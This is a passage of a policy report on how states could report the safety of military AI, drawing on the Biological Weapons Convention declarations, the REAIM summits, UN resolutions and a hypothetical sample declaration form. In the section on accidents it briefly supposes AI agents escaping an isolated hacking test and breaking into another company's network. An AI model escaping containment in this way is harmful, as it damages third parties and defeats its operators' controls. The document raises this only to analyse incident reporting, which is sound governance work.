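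By the end of the August session, delegations had formally or informally accepted 93.5 percent of the text, but the remaining passages are the ones on which they disagree most. These passages cover economic sanctions, who may pay for assistance, the role of the annual Meeting of States Parties, and whether the new bodies must also work by consensus. If they must, a single government could block their work, as it can now block the report.

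The group has one week left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. The annual Meeting of States Parties follows from 14 to 16 December and is due to set dates in 2027 for the Tenth Review Conference. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic, but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

Some delegates are already wondering privately whether a different forum would be better for the work, according to CBW Events. Its author, Richard Guthrie, suggests that the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. The protocol bans the use of biological weapons, so it would suit investigations of suspected attacks. It would do little for the declarations, which deal with laboratories in peacetime. States would presumably continue to submit those under the decisions of earlier Review Conferences, using the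 forms last revised in 2011.

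## What states report about military AI

No treaty requires states to report regularly on the safety of their military AI. Governments have instead endorsed several political texts with loosely worded promises to share information, and a few have published their armed forces' rules on AI.

Military AI here means any AI that armed forces develop, buy or use. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in The Hague in 2023, describes AI broadly as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. By that description, military AI includes drones that select their own targets, software that predicts when a truck will need a new gearbox, and tools that advise the people who make decisions. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that American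 forces used one such advisory tool, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026.

Suppose an army buys software that looks for tanks in drone footage. For the software to be safe, it has to behave as its designers intended, and the army has to test it in realistic conditions, including snow and camouflage netting, before using it. An operator must be able to question its suggestions and switch it off. The army must also prevent an enemy from corrupting the images used to train the software. If the software mistakes a school bus for a tank, the army needs to record the error, find the cause and correct it. A weapon that is safe in this sense can still cause harm or be used unlawfully, for example when a commander chooses a hospital as the target and the missile hits it as designed.

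Governments could report on the safety of military AI by publishing test results, describing what the operator does, or listing known errors, but so far they have promised much less.

### The 2023 declaration and the REAIM summits

The Political Declaration lists ten measures that states "should" take, several of which deal with safety. Under these, states should test military AI rigorously throughout its life, give each system a well-defined use, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They should also train the people who use it, partly to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much.

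Under a separate list in the declaration, endorsing states "will" make their commitment public and "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". The second of these is the declaration's only promise to disclose anything about military AI itself. It has no specified form, deadline or recipient, and "appropriate" is not defined. A government could claim to have kept the promise by publishing its test results for a targeting system, or by issuing a press release saying that its forces test AI carefully.

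The declaration also includes a transparency measure, under which states should make their methods, data sources and documentation transparent to "their relevant defense personnel", who should be able to audit them. This is sensible, since a ministry that cannot examine its own software has little to report to anyone else. But a state can fully comply without sharing any of this information with other governments.

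By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that the number had reached 54 by the following March, when the State Department hosted the first plenary meeting. The endorsing states planned three working groups, which could have decided what information to release and how often. However, the process stopped after the American administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

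The REAIM summits are a parallel series of meetings, open to companies and researchers as well as governments. The first two, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, produced general principles. The third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was supposed to put those principles into practice. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, is the most specific of these texts about sharing information between states.

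*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) invites governments and others to undertake confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". Governments could share their national policies, oversight arrangements, and methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, "where consistent with national security". They could also explore visits to facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. The biological exchange has counterparts to several of these measures, including voluntary visits and national points of contact. Neither *Pathways to Action* nor the Political Declaration mentions the Biological Weapons Convention.

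States that followed this advice would share how they assess risk, but not the results. For the tank-finding software, an army might explain that it tests every system in bad weather before use, without reporting whether the software passed.

*Pathways to Action* calls for audit trails and "mechanisms for incident reporting and lessons learned", but lists them among steps to take at the national level. A soldier whose software misidentified a school bus would report it up the chain of command, but the document does not call for the army to tell anyone outside. The international section mentions exchanging lessons learned, which a government could do by passing on a general warning about school buses without admitting that its own software had made the mistake.

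Fewer countries have endorsed the more detailed A Coruña text than the Seoul document, which over 60 endorsed. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending the A Coruña summit signed there, and that the United States and China did not. Several attendees said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 states, including Britain, France, Ukraine, Pakistan and South Korea, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

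China had already declined to support the Seoul document, mainly because of its language on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. The United States changed its position more recently. The Pentagon's January 2026 military AI strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, and its only limit on using AI is that the use be lawful.

### Views sent to the United Nations

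The UN General Assembly first took up military AI in 2024, when it adopted resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by a vote of 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions. The Assembly encouraged member states to share good practices and lessons learned. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons.

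The resolution asked for governments' views, so a government could answer in full by explaining what it thinks about AI and escalation, without mentioning any system its army owns. It also called for the views to be collected only once, with no annual update.

The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) reproduces the replies received by 11 April 2025 to a letter UN officials sent governments on 12 February. Thirty-one states, about 16 percent of the UN's 193 members, replied in time, as did the European Union. China, India, Israel and Russia were among them, so the report includes replies from several military powers that stayed out of *Pathways to Action*. It has no reply from the United States.

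The report summarizes the replies without attributing points to particular countries, although an annex contains the individual replies. Several states described their efforts to use AI in defense operations. Together, the states listed many ways AI could fail, including design flaws, poisoned data, poor testing, mistakes in selecting targets, and operators with too little training. A ministry starting its own safety program could use the list as a checklist, but a neighboring country would learn much less, because a state that warns about poisoned data in general has not revealed whether its own data are protected.

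In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a further resolution by 167 votes to 5, again with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. The United States had supported the previous year's resolution, but now warned of "a global governance regime" that would impose centralized control over the technology and American forces. The resolution set up only an informal exchange of views in Geneva.

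The exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Participants discussed responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, as Klare reports. Voluntary information exchange may be the easiest option to revive because it is among the mildest, but the participants agreed on little beyond the usefulness of further consultations. When the Assembly's disarmament committee returned to military AI that autumn, the United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss superintelligence in the military domain, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

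### Autonomous weapons and the US-China channel

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for longer than other military AI, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026, a group of governmental experts agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons and some basic principles, according to Burkhalter (2026), in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*

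The conference ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The decision does not oblige states to report what autonomous weapons they have or how they test them. The instrument could include such a duty, but CCW decisions require consensus, so any party could block it.

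Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, but the conference did not go that far. One of the seven was Brazil, whose ambassador, Frederico Meyer, also chairs the BWC Working Group. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," he said, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Disagreements over procedure also kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing treaty, which is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes the same body will one day examine reports on AI.

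Even a strong reporting duty under the CCW would probably leave a large gap. An instrument on autonomous weapons would cover a drone that chooses and attacks targets by itself, but perhaps not software like Maven, which suggests targets to a person. If the person approves each suggestion after a few seconds, an error in the software can have much the same result as an error in the drone.

In September 2026, the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel lets either government warn or question the other after something has gone wrong, which could be very important if an autonomous vessel strayed into the other side's waters. This is different from requiring regular reports on how systems were tested. Other countries will learn nothing from the channel unless the two governments publish what they exchange.

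| Text or decision | Support | What it asks states to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 states by March 2024 | "Appropriate information" on how they carry out its measures |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2024 | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstaining | Their views on opportunities and challenges, once |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Nothing specific; it convened an informal exchange |
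| REAIM *Pathways to Action*, February 2026 | 45 states | Policies, oversight arrangements and methods, voluntarily |
| CCW decision, November 2026 | Consensus of the conference | Nothing; experts will draft an instrument |

The texts with the broadest support are those that commit states to the least. The comparison is inexact because a state can vote for a UN resolution without agreeing to do anything itself, whereas a state that endorses the Political Declaration accepts its measures.

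### What governments publish at home

Some governments disclose more in their own rulebooks than any of these texts calls for. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version required realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials had to approve most weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, first before development began and again before troops received them. The deputy secretary of defense could waive this review for urgent military need.

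Foreign readers can learn from the directive what the Pentagon expects of a weapon's designers, but not how many weapons officials have reviewed or rejected, or how often they have used the waiver. Software that only suggests targets to a person would not normally need the senior review.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive on dependable AI, known as JSP 936, in November 2024. It applies to the ministry's AI in general, including office software and weapons, and covers each system from planning to disposal. Project teams must assess the risks, and designated senior officers are responsible for their part of the ministry's compliance. As with the American directive, the ministry can publish the rules without publishing the teams' risk assessments.

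Published rules are still useful because they let a member of parliament ask whether a particular drone went through the required review, and the minister cannot easily pretend that no review exists. Analysts can also learn from changes in the rules. Without knowing anything about a particular system, they could see from public documents that the Pentagon placed much less emphasis on responsible AI in January 2026 than it had three years earlier.

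Public lists of government AI largely omit military systems. US federal agencies publish annual inventories of how they use AI, but the Defense Department is exempt from listing its individual uses. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes, so they need not appear in the EU's public database of high-risk AI. The public could expect an inventory to include a forestry agency's use of image-recognition software to find diseased trees, but would probably have to learn from a contract notice or a journalist that an army was using the same software to find tanks.

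### Proposals for fuller reporting

Researchers proposed confidence-building measures for military AI before governments endorsed any of these texts. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made early proposals in *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organization in Washington. They wanted militaries to be more open about how they test AI, and suggested common international testing standards. They also proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, partly inspired by the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea. That agreement set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other, and the two navies met regularly to discuss incidents.

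The naval model covers behavior that the other side can see. If a robotic boat cuts across the bow of a foreign destroyer, the destroyer's crew will know, and both governments have a reason to discuss it. The model is less suited to the tank-finding software, because an enemy may never discover that the software misidentified a bus, and an army that disclosed the error would reveal a weakness the enemy could exploit.

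UNIDIR began by identifying which risks the measures should reduce. In *AI and International Security* (2023), Ioana Puscas separated risks from the technology, such as unreliable behavior, from risks to international security, such as miscalculation and escalation. This distinction affects what states would report. Test methods are relevant to a system's reliability, whereas a hotline helps only if another government has seen the system do something alarming.

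*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop report by Sarah Shoker and colleagues, focuses on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Its proposals include crisis hotlines, information sharing about incidents, joint exercises in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Some AI companies already publish system cards, so defense ministries could start from an existing format. But a ministry may retrain a commercial model on secret data or connect it to a weapon, and the company's card would not describe the altered system.

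In an August 2023 report, Shoker and colleagues suggested that governments could include its proposed measures in existing commitments, such as the Political Declaration. The revised declaration of that November gave governments a chance to do so. It promised "appropriate information", and they could have used a system card to show what that meant. The declaration's meetings have been halted since 2025, so its endorsers have no active forum in which to agree on a system card.

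When a country buys military AI from abroad, the supplier may hold the test results the country would need to report on the system's safety. Arguello (2026), in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, proposes that states address auditability and communication about incidents as part of procurement, and lists five governance questions to answer before signing a contract. Unless a buyer secures access to test records at that stage, it might have only the supplier's marketing material to report from.

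Governments have adopted parts of these proposals in general terms. The Political Declaration includes rigorous testing, *Pathways to Action* encourages states to share their methods, and the US-China channel resembles the proposed hotlines. None of the three commits a government to publish test results or report its accidents to other states on a regular schedule. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, the 2026 summit's *Pathways to Action* also left out three of the five core recommendations of the expert commission that the Dutch government had set up to guide the summits.

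The next REAIM summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027. The 45 states behind *Pathways to Action* could begin exchanging information without waiting for the United States, China or Russia. The text already describes what kinds of information to share, but the states would still have to agree on a form, a date and someone to receive the answers.

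## What the biological declarations imply for reporting on military AI safety

If the 45 states behind *Pathways to Action* want a reporting system for military AI, they could model it on the biological declarations. Each state would report annually on the safety of its military AI, much as it now reports its maximum-containment laboratories. States would not have to admit inspectors or give up any capability, so governments that reject binding rules might still take part.

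The proposal would make the world safer only if four premises hold:

1. Outsiders can observe something that marks out dangerous military AI, as a BSL-4 laboratory marks out work on dangerous pathogens.
2. A state can declare it at little cost to its own security.
3. Other governments can read the reports and question them.
4. The reports change what other governments believe, or how the reporting state behaves.

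Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, drew lessons for AI from the Biological Weapons Convention and four other security arrangements, and concluded that verification is essential. Ioana Puscas's 2024 UNIDIR report, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, also used the biological declarations as a precedent. Neither work sets out these four premises, so the judgments on them here are inferences from the biological record.

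### A visible sign of danger

BSL-4 containment is a poor proxy for a weapons program but a fair one for how dangerous an escape would be, because the viruses that require it are dangerous wherever they get out. BSL-4 laboratories are also expensive, hard to move and easy to recognize.

Arms control has usually relied on physical objects of this kind. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20, so inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the two missiles apart. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement that would reveal an AI system's harmful behavior before it happens. A declaration can be made without such a measurement, but it needs a category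 that officials can apply and foreign readers can recognize.

There are four obvious candidates for military AI.

| Candidate marker | Closest biological counterpart | What outsiders can observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing sites | BSL-4 buildings | Location, size and power supply | Much military AI runs on small computers |
| Test facilities | Safety equipment in a laboratory | Test ranges and published contracts | They are a sign of caution, not danger |
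| Review boards | Laws reported on Form E | Published rules and job titles | A board may approve everything |
| Fielded systems | The biodefense program | Purchases, exercises and use in war | The software inside a drone is invisible |

In AI, large computing sites most resemble BSL-4 laboratories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China, and possibly other countries, track AI chips and research and make limited declarations about them. This suits a plan to prevent superintelligence, since developers need enormous computing sites to train the most capable models. It suits military AI less well, since software like the tank-finding program in the previous section could run on a chip inside the drone. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 workshop report, explains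 that efforts to detect misuse have emphasized hardware because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. But it warns that better algorithms and openly available models probably make hardware controls insufficient. A list of computing sites would therefore miss many of the systems that help soldiers choose targets, much as a list of BSL-4 laboratories misses most work on anthrax.

Declarations of test facilities and review boards could miss the less careful militaries. An army with three test ranges is probably more careful than an army with none, but it would have more to declare. A government that bought target-finding software and sent it straight to the front, without a test facility or review board, could truthfully tick "nothing to declare".

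Fielded systems are the best of the four, if states define them by what they do. "Military AI" is too broad, because it includes software that predicts when a gearbox will fail. "Systems that select or recommend targets" is narrower and much closer to what worries other governments. Experience with the biological declarations also supports defining systems by what they do. Some of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed wanted the forms to describe research programs, because scientists can now do at small scale what once required large production.

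States would argue about the definition, but they might not have to settle it first. At a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024, participants pointed out that states had agreed on confidence-building measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. Outsiders could seldom check a state's answer, which is a harder problem. Satellites can photograph a drone on a runway, but not the software that determines whether it can attack by itself.

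### What disclosure would cost

Governments accept the biological declaration forms partly because they can state what a laboratory works on without revealing how well the country's defenses work. Even so, several of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees thought states were unlikely to disclose anything incriminating or not already available elsewhere.

This compromise would be harder to reach for AI, because safety information about a military AI system often reveals its military weaknesses. The most useful safety information is how often a system fails and under what conditions, which is also what an enemy would most like to know. If an army reported that its tank-finding software fails in snow, for example, its enemy would know when to attack. Laboratory safety is largely separate from military strength, so a defense laboratory could report that a technician had torn a glove without giving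 an enemy anything to use in battle.

A ministry can disclose some safety facts without giving up much security. It could report who may waive a safety review, or how many systems entered service without one, and an enemy would not learn how to defeat any of them. States therefore do not always have to trade security against legal and ethical concerns, although AI's rapid change and dual use encourage the belief that they must (Romansky 2025, *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*).

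At the UNIDIR workshop, delegates scored proposed measures from 1 (not acceptable) to 4 (highly acceptable). Publishing best practices and lessons learned about testing averaged 3.5, helping to train other countries' legal reviewers averaged 3.3, and publishing general information about how a state reviews the legality of AI weapons averaged 3.0. The scores come from a small group of states and may not represent the rest. The list did not include publishing a system's test results, so the scores show that governments find it fairly easy to exchange advice but not whether they would disclose failures.

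### Readers who can ask questions

Few governments study the biological declarations. According to Shearer and colleagues, those that do tend to read the declarations of neighbors, states with similar programs or states they already suspect, and few delegations reported raising questions with other governments. Military AI does not yet have even a secretariat to collect reports, as biology does, or a counterpart to Article V that would oblige states to consult one another about them.

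States could fairly cheaply set up a small office to forward questions and each name an official to answer them, but understanding the answers would be harder.

Suppose a ministry accurately reports that its software correctly labels 95 percent of tanks and 95 percent of other vehicles. On a road where 100 of every 10,000 vehicles are tanks, the software would flag 95 of the tanks and 495 of the other 9,900 vehicles. Only about one in six flagged vehicles would be a tank, so a reader would be wrong to take the ministry's figure to mean that 95 percent of them were.

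The problem is worse for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose which sources and tools to use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which hold less well for agents. One is that repeated trials are independent samples of stable behavior. An agent's early choices affect its later ones, so two headquarters that give the same planning system the same problem may receive different plans. The ministry could truthfully report that the system had passed its tests, and foreign readers would still not know how it would behave in the field.

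Richard and colleagues think testers could support narrower claims as their methods mature. For example, a ministry might say that it has tested a system for finding vehicles in open country by day and does not use it in other conditions. Foreign experts could learn from such a statement and ask how the system performs at dusk. If governments published the reports, university and company researchers could read them too. Many of those researchers already work with AI companies' system cards, so reports on military AI might attract more outside readers than the biological declarations have.

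### Effects on beliefs and conduct

Wasil and colleagues base their case for verification partly on the Soviet biological weapons program. They estimate that it employed more than 50,000 people and argue that it went undetected under the treaty because states reported on themselves. As the hypothetical example in an earlier section showed, a bare denial is weak evidence of compliance if states that cheat are almost as likely to issue one as states that comply.

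This evidence is very relevant to a state that denies having a banned weapon, but less so to one that reports on safety. A government with a secret germ program knows about it and wants to hide it, whereas a government with faulty targeting software may not know about the fault and has its own reasons to want it found, since the software might attack its own troops. That government may still exaggerate the software's reliability to impress an enemy or a foreign buyer. But in safety reporting, ignorance, which a declaration can help reduce, is at least as serious a problem as lying.

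Experience with the biological declarations offers some support for this. Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that gathering the information helped them understand their own biological research, build relationships with the institutions involved and notice changes spread across many government agencies. These are officials' own accounts, mostly from states that declare regularly, and nobody seems to have measured whether their laboratories became safer.

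The benefit could be larger for military AI. A navy and an air force may buy different versions of the same software, and a contractor may update one without telling anyone responsible for the other. Even a short annual form would require the defense ministry to keep a central list of its AI systems, with the current version and most recent test of each. Arguello warns that risk may emerge at any stage of a military AI system's life, which is another reason to maintain the list after systems enter service.

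A ministry could make such a list without sharing it with other countries. An international deadline would help mainly by giving the official in charge a reason to insist on answers from the armed services. That might not be enough, because many national contact points for the biological declarations still cannot make other ministries answer. Officials could also get into the habit of copying the previous year's form.

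### Reporting without a ban

The most important difference between the two fields is legal. States that submit biological declarations have all promised, in Article I of the Convention, never to develop or hold biological weapons, but no general ban covers military AI. The law of armed conflict limits how soldiers may use any weapon, but it does not prohibit an army from developing software that recommends targets.

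In a safety declaration, a state says that it carries out a dangerous activity safely, while in a restraint declaration it says that it does not carry out a prohibited one. The biological forms have no question about current weapons work, but states parties promised restraint when they joined the treaty, so readers can compare the forms with that promise. An unexplained fermenter at a vaccine institute matters because Article I prohibits growing anthrax for a weapon. Without that prohibition, readers would have no promise to check the institute's entry against.

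A military AI report would be in that position. It could show that a state has procedures, but no finding about the systems would prove that the state had done something forbidden. For example, Richard and colleagues describe Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026. Its AI agents are to scan defense intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". If the system later recommended striking a hospital, critics could say the testing had been poor. The department could reply that it had tested rigorously, and there would be no agreed rule for deciding who was right.

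The lack of a ban also makes lying safer. According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and even easier when no agreed rules give other countries the language for "naming and shaming". Russia's accusations against Ukraine were poorly supported, but their meaning was clear. An accusation that another country's AI was "not responsible enough" would be much vaguer.

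Exchanges of military information can still be useful without a ban. Miotto, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes building on the Vienna Document, under which members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) exchange information about their forces and announce large exercises. These exercises are legal, but advance notice makes a neighbor less likely to mistake one for an invasion. The CNAS (2021) proposals by Horowitz and Scharre similarly rely on every country's interest in avoiding an accidental war.

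Miotto's example is a good answer to the claim that reporting is pointless without a ban, but it does not support reporting without inspection. The Vienna Document provides for on-site inspections, and other countries can see tens of thousands of troops moving. Neither check would exist for an unverified report about software.

States could also make commitments to report against, such as a narrow promise never to let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Puscas calls promises like this constraint measures, and finds that states in multilateral talks have agreed to them less often than to measures for sharing information or cooperating. One such measure, in the 1999 Vienna Document, limits how often states may hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks. At the UNIDIR workshop, a proposal to agree on principles for high-risk uses, which could include refraining from AI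 in some of them, had the highest average score for expected impact (3.6) but a lower score for acceptability (3.2).

Alternatively, each state could report whether it follows its own published rules. The United States, for example, could report how many autonomous weapons had passed the senior review required by the Pentagon's directive and how many had received a waiver. This would replace a general assurance with a claim specific enough to be false. However, a government can write weak rules or change them at will, so two countries could both report full compliance while following very different standards.

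Supporters may regard safety reports as a first step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts limited declarations early in a plan that later adds binding limits and verification. The biological precedent is discouraging, because states have exchanged declarations since 1987 and the convention still has no verification system. Some states in the talks on autonomous weapons have insisted that confidence-building measures must not replace a binding agreement.

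### Updates and accidents between reports

A maximum-containment laboratory described in April will usually still be there in December, but software may change within a week, and a contractor can install an update on thousands of drones at once. An error in that update would affect every one of them without changing the number of systems reported on the annual form.

An AI system can also change without an update. In an example titled "Nothing to declare", Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that maintains a picture of activity at sea while officers work in shifts. It gives each new officer its observations and its own inferences without distinguishing between them. The accumulated inferences affect its later behavior, but they did not exist when testers examined it. The software version is the same, so nothing prompts a new test. On a form like the biological one, an honest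 official could tick "nothing new to declare" even though the old test results no longer described the system.

Accidents would be even harder to capture, because they are events and the main biological forms list facilities. Richard and colleagues note that in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their programs for evaluating AI models, in incidents that involved cyber capabilities. To take a hypothetical case, an annual form could miss an accident in which a civilian company tests its AI agents' hacking skills on computers it believes are isolated, and the agents get out and break into another company's network.

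A complete list of the company's computing sites and test facilities could still omit the most important safety fact, that the isolation had failed. A form with a question about isolation might even mislead readers, because the company would answer that its agents were isolated. Similarly, a laboratory can have all the equipment for maximum containment but staff who use it badly.

The victim might notice the break-in first, and the company might need another week to trace it to its own agents. If the company completed a safety form during that week, it could honestly report no incident. An army could do the same if it learned of a serious failure late, and from the victim.

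If military AI reports followed only the annual timetable of the biological declarations, a state would not have to report an accident that happened on 2 January 2027 until 15 April 2028. Form B of the biological declarations partly addresses this delay. According to the forms that UNODA publishes, a state should give an initial report promptly after learning of an unusual outbreak, then follow it with annual reports. An agreement on military AI could likewise call for prompt notice when a system causes serious harm outside the state's own forces.

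Governments would probably be most willing to send such notices when another country already knew about the accident. Patients and doctors notice an outbreak, but the survivors of a mistaken air strike may never learn that software recommended the target.

### A sample declaration

The following one-page declaration is an illustration. The form is hypothetical, and the country and all its answers are invented.

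| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Systems in service that select or recommend targets | 14: nine recommend targets to a person; five on warships fire automatically at incoming missiles and drones |
| 2. Rules and responsible office | A public directive on military AI, amended in March; a named office answers foreign questions |
| 3. Review before use | 11 systems passed the full review; two entered service under an urgent-need waiver |
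| 4. Testing | The ministry tested 12 systems in realistic conditions; a team independent of the developer took part for eight |
| 5. Age of the evidence | The oldest test results in use are 26 months old; five systems have had updates since their last test |
| 6. Human control | An operator can stop every system; operators repeat their training each year |
| 7. Incidents | Military units reported six; the ministry investigated four and withdrew one system |
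| 8. Restraint | No system may attack people without a person's approval |

The first seven fields make up a safety declaration, and the last is a restraint declaration. Each would leave out something important, and experience with the biological declarations suggests what to expect.

| Field | What it would reveal | What it would hide | Relevant biological experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems | How far the state has automated targeting | The number of copies, and software the ministry does not count as AI | Germany and Australia defined biodefense differently, so their programs were hard to compare |
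| 2. Rules | The state's own standard, and whom to contact | Whether anyone follows the rules | Form E has boxes for laws but not for enforcement |
| 3. Review | How often officials use waivers | How strict the review is, and any secret project outside it | The United States left three secret projects out of its declarations |
| 4. Testing | Whether the state tests its systems, and who does it | The conditions and the results | A BSL-4 entry implies good equipment but does not include inspection results |
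| 5. Age of the evidence | Whether testing keeps up with updates | Changes in behavior without an update | States can tick "nothing new to declare" for years |
| 6. Human control | A claim that others can quote later | How long operators spend on a decision, and whether they ever refuse | A careful laboratory and a careless one can submit the same entry |
| 7. Incidents | Whether units report errors and the ministry responds | Errors that nobody noticed or admitted | A laboratory that reports accidents may be safer than one that reports none |
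| 8. Restraint | A specific promise that the state could break | Any secret exception | The Soviet Union broke the promise it made in Article I |

As with Germany's biodefense figures, readers could check some of these answers against each other. Eleven reviewed systems and two with waivers make 13, but the state has 14. The fourteenth may be older than the review process, or someone may have put it into service without permission. Two systems had no realistic testing, and a foreign official could ask whether they were the two with waivers. The automatic weapons on warships raise a question about the promise in the last field, because a radar could mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone.

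A 2013 group of experts on outer space recommended asking who could confirm that a state had carried out a measure. Outsiders could confirm only part of the sample declaration. Any reader could find the public directive, and journalists or foreign intelligence agencies might identify many of the 14 systems. Only the ministry would know whether the figures for reviews, tests and incidents were right. Other governments could probably discover that the promise of restraint was false only after the state had broken it.

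The form uses totals so that an enemy cannot tell which systems are weak. This works less well for small countries. If a state with only one targeting system reported updating it without retesting it, an enemy would know which system to attack. The state could share those figures only with governments it trusted, but then fewer readers could question them.

States would probably fill in the field on rules first, because much of the answer is already public. They would be slower to disclose waivers, untested updates and incidents, which are among the most useful facts. If officials counted every submission equally, as they do for the biological declarations, participation could look high even if those fields were blank. Publishing a table of which fields each state had answered would show the gaps.

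Two friendly governments could try the form before anyone proposed it more widely. Each could complete it, then let a few of the other's experts visit and check one field, such as the age of the evidence, against the ministry's internal records. The host would control what the experts saw, as in voluntary biological visits, but they would learn whether the ministry could produce a record to support each number, without needing to see how any weapon had performed in tests.
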